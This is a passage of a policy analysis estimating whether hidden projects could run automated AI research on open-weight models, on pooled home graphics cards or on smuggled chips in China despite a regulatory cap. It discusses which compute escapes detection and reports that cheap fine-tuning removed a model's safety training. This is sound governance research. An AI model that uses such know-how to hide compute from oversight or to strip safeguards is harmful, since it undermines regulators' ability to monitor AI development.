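The H200 test produced 147 tokens per second on 16 chips. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this gives a low value of about 9 tokens per second per H100e. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.6, an older Moonshot model, gives a higher value. It is 500 million tokens per second for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, which is about 62 per H100e when spread over about 8 million H100e. But K2.6 uses only about 32 billion parameters per token. If output falls in proportion to the parameters in use, K3.1 Pro would produce about 19 tokens per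 second per H100e.

Some open models need far less. DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1 Flash in September 2026. The model has 552 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for each output token. The company says the model's stored results take up a quarter as much fast memory as its predecessor's. DeepSeek publishes the weights in an 8-bit format, so they should take up a little over half a terabyte. The same scaling gives about 125 tokens per second per H100e.

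| Model and basis of the estimate | Tokens per second per H100e | Agents on one server (20 H100e) | Agents on 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, H200 test | 9 | 5 | 2,600 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, scaled from Epoch AI | 19 | 11 | 5,500 |
| Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI | 62 | 36 | 18,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scaled from Epoch AI | 125 | 71 | 36,000 |

The table's figures are accurate to within a factor of two or three at best. The first row divides total output by 35 tokens per second, although no single request in the H200 test reached that speed. The other rows assume large, well-run installations, and one server would do worse. The long inputs in Epoch AI's estimate look realistic. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* reports that V4.1 Flash, running for DeepSeek's customers on Huawei chips, receives an average of 98,000 input tokens and writes 138 tokens per second for each request.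 At that speed, a pool would run about a quarter as many agents, each four times as fast.

In a real project f and u are below 1, but lowering one has the opposite effect on the numbers in the table from lowering the other. If half of the chips run experiments and the agents spend half of their time waiting for results, the two effects cancel and the numbers stay the same.

One server has about 1/85,000 of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If λ, the parallelisation exponent, is 0.5, research on a single server would go almost 300 times as slowly as at OpenAI, even with equally good software. Research on a pool of 10,000 H100e, with several thousand agents at work, would go about 13 times as slowly. The pool would need about 500 servers, enough to fill a small data centre or many server rooms, and some 7 megawatts of electricity before cooling.

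### Why published weights stay published

Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can keep its files on a single hard disk. A developer that regrets a release can delete its own copy and ask Hugging Face to take the files down, but other people will still have their copies, and nobody keeps a list of who they are. *China Focus* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says that cumulative downloads of Chinese open-weight language models have passed 10 billion. Many of these are repeat downloads by automated systems, so the number of people with a copy is much smaller, but a government would have to find all of them to remove every copy.

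Even an unpublished model is hard to get rid of. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that developers routinely make many copies of a model during training, on different chips and at successive stages. Staff could also extract the weights more easily than outsiders could. He considers verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If a developer had shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might still prevent further spread, but they could hardly prove that they had succeeded.

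A licence gives a model's developer little control over a private project. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, companies that sell access to the model and take in more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the model's name. Anyone else may use, modify and redistribute it. DeepSeek's licence for V4.1 Flash is even more permissive.

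Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data before they publish the model. Moonshot did this with cybersecurity data for K3.1 Pro. It reports that the final model solves 81% of the problems in a difficult internal security test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the restriction. The same approach would work badly against automated research, because the skills involved are mostly programming and data analysis, which are what customers pay for. Safeguards that developers add through training are even weaker. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten examples and less than $0.20 of fine-tuning undid a model's safety training. It notes that the same attack worked on a closed model whose owner let customers fine-tune it. The owner of a closed model can stop offering that service, however.

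Most regulatory thresholds apply to training, so they don't cover a server that only runs a model. The European Union's limit of 10²⁵ operations applies to the developer's training run, which ended before anyone downloaded the model. The revoked American executive order also covered computing clusters, but only those capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. A server with eight B300s performs about 4 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second, about 1/2,500 of that threshold. It draws about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car, so electricity records or satellite pictures won't reveal it.

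A lower threshold is possible. Barnett favours limits on training because they need to cover only large clusters, and he warns that a dangerous model, once released, would force governments to monitor even the small clusters able to run it. He mentions limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would work for large models such as K3, which needs over 1.5 TB. Inspectors would then have to watch for linked machines, because neither of the two in the H200 test could have held the model alone. They would also have to visit universities, hospitals and ordinary companies, most of which use their servers for other purposes. Gomes would build a mechanism into the chips to certify what each one is running. In principle, that could reach a single server, but the chips already in use lack it.

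### How far open models trail closed ones

Published weights matter to a cap only if the models are good enough to do research. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, found a lag of four to seven months, but it looked only at cyber tasks.

The gap varies a great deal by task. IT之家's report includes a table, apparently from Moonshot, in which K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released a month before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, scores 66.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 58.2%. On a version of the test with scientific tasks, K3.1 Pro scores 38.1% and Astra 68.1%. Developers may also tune their models to the tests whose results they publish. K3.1 Pro's thirteenth place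 on Agent Arena, where users set the tasks, suggests a wider gap than the coding scores do. The cyber estimate may become less informative about research if other open developers follow Moonshot in leaving out security data.

If a closed model becomes able to automate AI research and open-weight models still lag by four to seven months, anyone with a suitable server could download a model with the same ability after that time. A cap on the leading companies would give only those months before the capability spread beyond their control, unless it also stopped open developers from publishing. Meanwhile, the capped companies would be ahead in everything else, including chips.

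Without a cap, the lag would probably matter less. Once automated researchers were at work, the leading company's software might double every few weeks, so a four-month-old model would be far behind the frontier even though it could do research. Open developers would reach the first automated researcher on roughly the old schedule, then fall further behind.

The lag also depends on what the leaders do. Some open developers train their models on the answers of closed models, a practice called distillation. If the leaders stopped offering their newest models to customers, open developers could no longer learn from them this way. But leaders are easier to catch if they stop improving their models. The projection also assumes that companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek will keep giving away models that are expensive to train. They could stop for commercial reasons or because the Chinese government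 told them to.

The AI Futures Project's example of a ban on research with models less than nine months old looks weak. With open models four to seven months behind closed ones, the best open model would be more capable than the best closed model a regulated company could use for research. An unregulated group with one server would then have better AI researchers than OpenAI, though far fewer of them.

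### What available models manage as researchers

AI research takes engineering, such as writing code and running experiments, and judgement about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Benchmarks mostly test the engineering, which is easier to score, so high scores are weak evidence that an open model could do research without people.

If agents can write the code and run the experiments, but choose poor experiments or draw weak conclusions, a few good scientists could make up for those weaknesses. This is the situation in Tadepalli's model, where human researchers do the tasks that AI can't. A hidden project with ten experts and a few servers might get a lot of work out of the models that anyone can already download, but how fast the experts could work would limit its progress.

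One benchmark, PostTrain Bench, does cover a research task. It tests how well an AI agent can improve another language model through further training, which is a real but narrow part of AI research. In IT之家's published table, K3.1 Pro scores 36.5, against 44.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 43.8 for Opus 5.5 and 41.9 for Astra. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, also an open model, scores 34.5, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 30.5. Flash therefore gets about five sixths of K3.1 Pro's score, and the same chips could run more than six times as many Flash agents. Whether the extra agents make up for the lower score depends on whether research needs many attempts or a few good ones.

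Moonshot reports on the Kimi blog that K3.1 Pro built a simulator of a walking human body and improved the controller over 167 rounds of work, with 420 reviews of the results. The simulated person collapsed within seconds at first and walked for 11.2 seconds by the end. When one method of improving the arm movements failed, the agent stopped adjusting it and ran separate tests on the simulator. This is closer to research than most benchmarks are, but Moonshot chose the example, and the goal was clear from the beginning.

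Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by keeping K3's base model and putting more resources into post-training. In about three months, the score on Agent Arena, which measures how much better than average a model does with users, rose from 0.9% for K3 to 5.1% for K3.1 Pro. Anyone with K3's weights could attempt the same without paying for a new base model. Moonshot hasn't said how much computing power the extra post-training took, but a group with 20 H100e presumably couldn't have done it.

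### Whether heavier inference makes open weights matter less

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord gives a reason to worry less about open weights. If a developer improves a model by training it for longer, the developer pays once and everyone who downloads the weights benefits for free. If the improvement comes from letting the model reason for longer on each task, users pay for it on every task. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much inference is worth about five times as much training. A model that uses 100 times as much inference would then perform like one with about 25 times as much training, but people without many chips could not afford to run it that way.

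The argument depends on how much somebody wants to use the model. Ord gives a rough formula for the total computing power that a model takes over its lifetime:

C ≈ N·D + C_post + d·N·I

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data, C_post the compute used for post-training, d the number of tasks and I the number of tokens per task. N appears in both of the main terms, so inference takes more compute than the main training run once the model has generated more tokens than it was trained on. Ord assumes about 10 trillion training tokens for a model of GPT-4's generation. A pool of 10,000 H100e running K3.1 Pro at 19 tokens per second per H100e would take about 20 months to generate that many. Until then, having the weights for free would have saved the project more compute than it had used to run them, even without counting post-training. Ord is right about a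 company with hundreds of millions of users, but a covert research project of this size would use the model much less, so its saving would be large.

Developers have also found ways to shift the computation for reasoning back into training. Ord describes one method: let a model reason at length, train a new model to reach the same answers directly, and repeat. He was unsure whether it would work for language models. K3.1 Pro's gains came from large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the successful ones. This takes a lot of inference, but Moonshot ran it before releasing the model.

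Falling prices weaken the argument further. Gomes cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in about two years, and an Epoch AI analysis that found declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. These figures end in early 2025, but prices have kept falling. Metro Libre gives K3.1 Pro's price as $10 per million output tokens, a third below K3's. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that V4.1 Flash costs $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak and twice that at peak times.

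At 35 tokens per second, an agent writes 126,000 tokens an hour, which costs about $1.26 on K3.1 Pro and 8 cents on V4.1 Flash. Agents also reread earlier text, and rereading 100,000 stored tokens 250 times in an hour would add about 8 cents at DeepSeek's off-peak rate. New input would cost extra, but a V4.1 Flash agent would still cost well under a dollar an hour, so a group with a modest budget could afford hundreds.

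These prices come from large, busy installations, and a lone server can't match them. Pipeshift notes that over 90% of the input in Moonshot's coding traffic is already in the company's cache of earlier results, and that a new installation can't count on this. Chips are also still scarce. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reports that DeepSeek began limiting free users on 16 November 2026 because it didn't have enough chips and data centres, after weekly use of V4.1 Flash on one popular marketplace had quadrupled in two months. Ord's point that running a model at scale is expensive applies to DeepSeek, but the same article also reports that Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max uses nearly half as many tokens per attempt as before and costs 58% less per task.

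Prices fall fastest for a fixed level of ability, while the best current model stays expensive to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, uses more than three times as many parameters per token as K2.6 did. Ord's argument therefore holds for a group that needs the newest model and a very large number of agents, but not for one that can make do with last year's ability, which gets cheaper to run every month. If year-old models become able to automate research, the need for heavy inference will have delayed the problem by a year or two at most.

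Hardware costs fall by only about 30% a year, by the figures Gomes cites, so most of the decline in prices has come from better models and software. If a government cap stopped the release of new models, a hidden pool would still have the last ones published, but its operators would have to find any further savings themselves.

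## Home computers and gaming cards pooled over the internet

The smaller open-weight models don't need a server. Gomes mentions Ollama and LM Studio, two programs that run compressed models on a home computer, where no cloud provider can see them. Owners could also pool their machines over the internet, as volunteers have done for scientific projects since the 1990s. An estimate of their potential combined computing power has to start from sales figures.

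### The stock of gaming cards and Macs

Companies shipped about 44.8 million desktop graphics cards in 2025 and 11.2 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026). If a card lasts four or five years, about 200 million are in use, close to the 193 million forecast for 2030 in Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (2026). Nvidia also shipped about 6.1 million graphics processors for notebooks and compact PCs in one quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* (2026). At that rate, another 100 million could be in use.

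Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 5090, has about 0.42 times the H100's peak 8-bit speed, so it counts as 0.42 H100e. Most cards are much slower. IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026) reports a survey of players on Steam, the largest store for PC games. The most common card was the RTX 5070, at about 0.12 H100e, with a share of only 3.7%. The most common memory size was 8 GB, typical of cheaper cards. If the average is about 0.07 H100e, 300 million cards have a combined peak speed of roughly 20 million H100e, about the same as all the dedicated AI chips sold by the end of 2025. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

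The data-centre stock is growing much faster, and Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, or at the somewhat lower recent rate, it would reach 50 to 65 million H100e by the end of 2026. Jon Peddie Research expects desktop card sales to fall to 33.6 million in 2028. It blames the latest drop mainly on memory prices, which rose because AI companies were buying so much memory.

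Apple doesn't publish how many Macs it sells, but suppose 100 million Macs with the company's own chips are in use. An ordinary one does about 4 trillion operations per second, so together they equal only about 200,000 H100e. But a Mac can read its memory at around 100 GB per second, 3% of the H100's speed, and memory speed often limits inference more than arithmetic does. By memory speed, the same Macs equal about 3 million H100s. Macs can also have far more memory than a gaming card. Apple has sold a desktop model, the Mac Studio, with 512 GB, enough to hold DeepSeek V4.1 Flash compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The machine would run only one or two agents and be slow to read long documents, but its owner would have a much better model than any that fits on a gaming card.

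### What one card can do

Peak figures exaggerate what a pool of home computers could deliver. Tim Sweeney, whose company makes the game Fortnite, has claimed that its players' machines draw up to 30 gigawatts. Wccftech's *Fortnite Gamers’ PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers* points out that this figure counts every player, though most are not playing at any given moment.

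A card's memory limits which models it can run. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025) calculates this limit for the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB (29.8 GiB) of memory. The software needs about 2 GiB, and the intermediate results stored for a text of 8,000 tokens take up another 6.6 GiB. The remaining 21 GiB or so can hold about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each. With 20,000 tokens of text, the stored results grow to 15 GiB, and the largest model that fits has about 25 billion parameters. An agent with 100,000 tokens of text would need about 80 GiB for the stored results alone, unless the model were designed to store less.

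The RTX 5090 reads about 1,790 GB per second from its memory. It must read all 21.6 GB of a model with 40 billion parameters for each token, so it can generate at most 83 tokens per second for one user, and perhaps 50 in practice. At 35 tokens per second per agent, one card can run one agent. A pool of 24,000 cards, about 10,000 H100e, would then run about 24,000 agents. That is within the range estimated for the same computing power in a data centre, but the agents would use a much weaker model.

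Few home computers reach this level. In the Steam survey, 2.3% of machines had a card with 24 GB, and a year earlier 0.36% had an RTX 5090 (Lilly, 2025, *GeForce RTX 5070 Cracks Top 10 GPU List In Steam Survey*). If these shares hold across 300 million cards, about 8 million have 24 GB or more, which is roughly 2 million H100e. Steam users probably have better cards than other people, which would make this an overestimate. The survey is also noisy, since the 24 GB share fell by 3.1 points in a single month.

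The cost of electricity is another obstacle. A computer with an RTX 5090 uses about 0.75 kilowatts under heavy load, which costs about 13 cents an hour at typical American household prices. At 50 tokens per second, that comes to about 70 cents per million tokens. DeepSeek charges 60 cents per million output tokens off-peak for a much better model, though it also charges for input. Nobody would pool home computers to save money unless a cap made the better models scarce or expensive.

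### How far one-card models trail the frontier

Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one gaming card with the best models of any kind. The single-card models lagged by an average of 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and by a little over seven months on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two sets of difficult questions. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, they lagged by an average of 12.4 months. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, while OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 52. The best closed model of that summer, GPT-5, scored 69.

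The measurements end in August 2025, and they probably understate the lag for research. The tests are mostly short questions, while an automated researcher has to work with long texts, for which a gaming card has too little memory. Epoch AI also notes that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. However, scores on LM Arena were rising faster for one-card models than for frontier models. The best open-weight models of 2026 are only about four months behind the frontier, but they are too large to help the owner of a gaming card much. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 70 times as many parameters as an RTX 5090 can hold.

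### Separate copies and split models

If each home computer runs its own copy of a small model, the computers hardly need to communicate. At 35 tokens per second, an agent writes about 12 MB of text a day, which a home connection can upload in a couple of seconds. Each computer has to download the weights once, and at 21.6 GB they are smaller than many video games. Some computers can also leave the pool without disturbing the rest if the agents save their work regularly.

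Several computers could instead share one large model, with each holding a few of its layers. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 50 RTX 5090s, and every token would have to pass through all 50 in turn. If a message takes 30 milliseconds to travel from one home to the next, a token takes 1.5 seconds, and an agent writes fewer than 60,000 tokens a day, compared with 3 million in a data centre. The computers could work on other agents' tokens in the meantime, so the pool would produce much more in total, but each agent would still take about 50 days to do what an agent in a data centre does in one. If a computer dropped out, the pool would have to replace it and recompute the results it had stored.

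This arrangement suits work where nobody is waiting for a particular answer. Prime Intellect, a company that builds pooled networks, split models this way for SYNTHETIC-2, a project to generate training data. Research agents are less suited to it because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

### Training over the internet

Training normally requires much more communication than inference. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that during training, the chips in a data centre update one another several times a second. Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* puts internet bandwidth at 100 to 1,000 times less than that inside a data centre. Pluralis, which builds pooled networks, argues that the gap is not a fundamental obstacle.

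Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. At that speed, home computers that exchanged full updates after every batch of training data would need about 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Keeping each exchange under ten minutes would limit the model to about 600 million parameters.

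DiLoCo, a training method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes exchanges less frequent. Each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before they all combine their changes, which reduces communication up to 500-fold and lowers quality only slightly. Later versions use fewer bits to send the changes, send only the largest ones, or spread the exchange over the time the chips spend computing.

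DiLoCo becomes less efficient as the number of participants grows. Going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need six times as many operations as a data centre to reach the same quality, and a million would need about 15 times as many. A million participants is far more than researchers have tested.

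Training also takes several times as much memory per parameter as inference, so a home card that can run a model with 40 billion parameters can train one with only a few billion. Pluralis gets around this limit by splitting the model across participants and compressing the data that passes between them up to 100-fold. It has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, and one with 7.5 billion on a volunteer network.

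| Effort | Size | Compared with the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, peak in 2020 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second | 100 days at this speed would match the training of GPT-4 |
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect), 2024 | 10 billion parameters, 6 × 10²² operations | About 1/300 of GPT-4's training |
| Largest pooled training runs by December 2025 | Up to 40 billion parameters, 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations | About 1/1,000 of the largest runs, such as Grok 4 |
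| Templar (Covenant AI), December 2025 | 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in actual use | About 1/300 of Microsoft's largest Atlanta data centre |

Folding@home used volunteers' home computers to simulate proteins rather than for AI. At its peak, during the COVID-19 pandemic, it was faster than the world's 500 largest supercomputers combined. The other projects trained language models, but largely on rented or donated data-centre chips, so they are weak evidence about what home computers can do. INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had trained conventionally with a similar amount of computation. In December 2025, Covenant AI was using Templar to train a 72-billion-parameter model.

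Pooled training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts the trends will last that long, because pooled projects would have to attract an enormous number of chips. It estimates that today's largest networks could still grow 30- to 3,000-fold, which would make them roughly the size of Folding@home at the low end and comparable to Bitcoin, whose miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, at the high end.

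Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over the internet because most of the work is inference. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines ran copies of a model with 32 billion parameters to generate attempts at tasks, and a smaller group of chips updated the model. The generating machines used four times as much computing power as the updating ones, and they could keep working with a slightly outdated copy while waiting for the new one. Prime Intellect's next and larger project, INTELLECT-3, used a single data centre. Still, a hidden group that wanted to improve an open-weight model would find this kind of training much easier to pool than training from scratch.

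### Who would organise a pool and who would notice

The organisers so far have been companies, mainly Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Pluralis and Covenant AI. They work in the open, and several run websites where anyone can follow a training run. A government could order them to stop. A volunteer project with no company behind it would be harder to stop, but it would have to recruit thousands of strangers. Investigators could join too, and perhaps see the other members' internet addresses.

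Matching Folding@home's peak today would take about 23,000 RTX 5090s running at full speed. Folding@home attracted volunteers because it did medical research during a pandemic. A forbidden AI project would probably have to pay its members, and Bitcoin is evidence that payment can attract far more hardware. But Bitcoin's specialised machines can't run AI models, and its miners can openly sell what they earn. A criminal could instead take over home computers with malware, though owners of expensive gaming cards would probably notice the noise and the slower games.

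A state or a rich company could buy the cards itself, but it would gain nothing by scattering them over the internet. It would put them in one building with fast connections, which would be a small data centre with unusual chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes communities that train models over the internet from large companies that link their own distant sites. Training across a company's own sites is no easier to hide than ordinary training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a run across a dozen sites that would draw 10 gigawatts in total.

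Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic of distributed training, although skilled operators might disguise it. Training would be easier to detect than separate agents, because it keeps home computers uploading at full speed for long periods, while agents send a few megabytes a day. Electricity use wouldn't reveal the agents either, because a computer with an RTX 5090 uses less power than many electric heaters. A hundred friends with such cards could run a hundred agents with little risk of discovery, but they would have only 42 H100e of computing power, about as much as two servers.

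### How much slower research would be

The time-stretch calculation converts these sizes into delays relative to OpenAI, which has 1.7 million H100e. If Templar uses its chips as efficiently as Epoch AI assumes for data centres, its speed corresponds to about 1,500 H100e. Folding@home's figure counted mostly 32-bit operations. Current gaming cards do eight times as many 8-bit operations as 32-bit ones, so a pool of the same size built from them would have about 10,000 H100e. In a very optimistic case, a tenth of all owners of cards with at least 24 GB of memory would contribute eight hours a day, providing about 70,000 H100e on average.

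| Pool | Share of OpenAI's compute | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar, 1,500 H100e | 0.09% | 8 times as long | 34 times | 1,100 times |
| Folding@home's peak with today's cards, 10,000 H100e | 0.6% | 4.7 times | 13 times | 170 times |
| A tenth of large gaming cards, 70,000 H100e | 4% | 2.6 times | 4.9 times | 24 times |

The calculation assumes equally good software, which a pool of home computers wouldn't have. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models of any size have been 8 points behind the best closed ones on average, by Epoch AI's capabilities index. A model small enough for one card can't be closer than that. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the inference penalty for a gap of 16 points. If that penalty compounds evenly, a gap of 8 points multiplies the compute needed for the same work by 3 to 11. A pool of 10,000 H100e would then do only as much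 as 900 to 3,000 H100e running the best closed models. With λ = 0.5, research would take 24 to 43 times as long as at OpenAI. This is somewhat too pessimistic because the part of the pool that runs experiments doesn't need a clever model.

Experiments are the greater difficulty. A home card has less than half the computing power of an H100, and Barnett's trend implies that the median innovation in 2028 will need 1,000 H100s. Home computers could work together on an experiment of that size only with methods like DiLoCo, which require many extra operations. They would be better suited to testing many small ideas separately or generating attempts for reinforcement learning. If experiments are hard to replace with more AI labour, a pool of home computers will take longer than the table shows, and adding more cards will not help much until they can train larger models together.

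## Smuggled AI chips in China

Smuggled chips are the same data-centre chips that American companies use, so they don't have the weaknesses of home computers. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Smugglers buy the chips through companies in other countries, many of them in South-East Asia, and send them on to China. They don't publish their sales, so every figure for the total number smuggled is an estimate.

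### How Epoch AI arrives at 660,000

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents for the chips and servers that smugglers had physically moved into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, a practice that is generally legal.

Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips were smuggled into China in two ways, by looking at chips leaving legitimate supply chains and at chips reaching Chinese buyers. For the first estimate, it added up the cases that indictments and press investigations had described in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that had clearly failed. These came to about 157,000 chips with the combined computing power of about 282,000 Nvidia H100s, or about a quarter of the computing power that China had bought legally or made itself.

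Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of this figure. In the first, American prosecutors accuse people connected to the server maker Super Micro of diverting servers with about 141,000 H100e. The second involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, and Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as about 111,000 H100e.

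Epoch AI then lowers its count, since an allegation may be false and a diverted chip may never arrive. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also subtracts about 20% for errors in the reporting. At the midpoints of these ranges, the known cases total roughly 150,000 H100e.

The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have found. Epoch AI's median guess is 25%, which raises the estimate from 150,000 to 600,000, close to the 530,000 that its full simulation gives for the export side. A rate of 10% would give 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% only 190,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from this rate, and there are no good data on it. Epoch AI based its guess partly on tax evasion, where about 25% of offences come to light, and corporate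 fraud, where the figure is 33%.

On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of brokers by the number of chips each one sells. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 brokers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It raised the upper limit for April to July 2025, when the United States also blocked the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China. It then added about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

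Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the export side. The combined interval starts at 290,000, higher than the lower end of either estimate. Averaging narrows a range in this way when the errors are unrelated, but the two estimates share several cases and much of the same press coverage, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

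Chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The median estimate for smuggled chips is about 3.3% of that stock, the low estimate about 1.5% and the high estimate 8%. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the high estimate more than half.

### Trade records and other estimates

An earlier estimate is much lower, mainly because it covers less time. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, gives a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated small purchases through shell companies and large orders by cloud companies serving as fronts. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims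 implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's median for 2024 is 169,000 chips. The difference is larger in H100e (159,000 against 103,000 for CNAS) because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers moved fewer of the older A100s. Epoch AI estimates another 480,000 H100e for 2025, when smugglers moved more chips and about half were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each equivalent to more than two H100s. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate only weakly confirms CNAS's, because Epoch AI took its model of the brokers largely from CNAS.

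Customs records offer a more independent check. According to a September 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would produce this kind of gap, because smugglers have reason to mislabel shipments leaving Malaysia, where American investigators might look for them, but less reason to mislabel them on entry to China, where selling the chips is legal. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers at the country's main airport seized 30 AI servers declared as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

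Prices in the known cases on Epoch AI's list are roughly $18,000 to $25,000 per H100e. At those prices, the missing $3.2 billion would buy 130,000 to 180,000 H100e, or 20 to 27% of the median estimate. The gap covers only one country and only the shipments that Chinese customs recorded as servers, so the total could be much larger. But the gap may also include ordinary servers, or goods that passed through Malaysia without entering its trade statistics. The trade is so large that even a small inconsistency in the records could matter. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to almost $1.9 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and the March 2025 figure alone is more than half of the two-year gap.

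In November 2026 the news site The Information reported that a network of companies linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, had imported about 240,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, worth at least $7.5 billion. If all of them were in China, they would make up about half of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate. But the total appears to include the $4.6 billion of chips that Megaspeed imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, and Nvidia found most of those at Megaspeed's own sites. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) adds that part of the network's business was providing access to computing power, and that it is unclear how much hardware crossed the border. Subtracting the 86,000 chips that Nvidia counted leaves at most about 154,000. That is still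 about three times what Epoch AI had listed for Megaspeed, which makes the low end of Epoch AI's interval less likely.

### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

The US Department of Justice unsealed the largest indictment on 19 March 2026, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). The indictment accuses Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a buyer in South-East Asia. Super Micro is not a defendant. The indictment identifies only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, all in April and May 2025, but also alleges that most of the buyer's orders went there.

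Sun allegedly helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 for an American official who had come to inspect the real ones, which were already in China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports this and his guilty plea to four counts in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the court plans to sentence him in September 2027, Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive. Liaw's trial was due to start on 2 November. Two weeks after that date, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as unproven.

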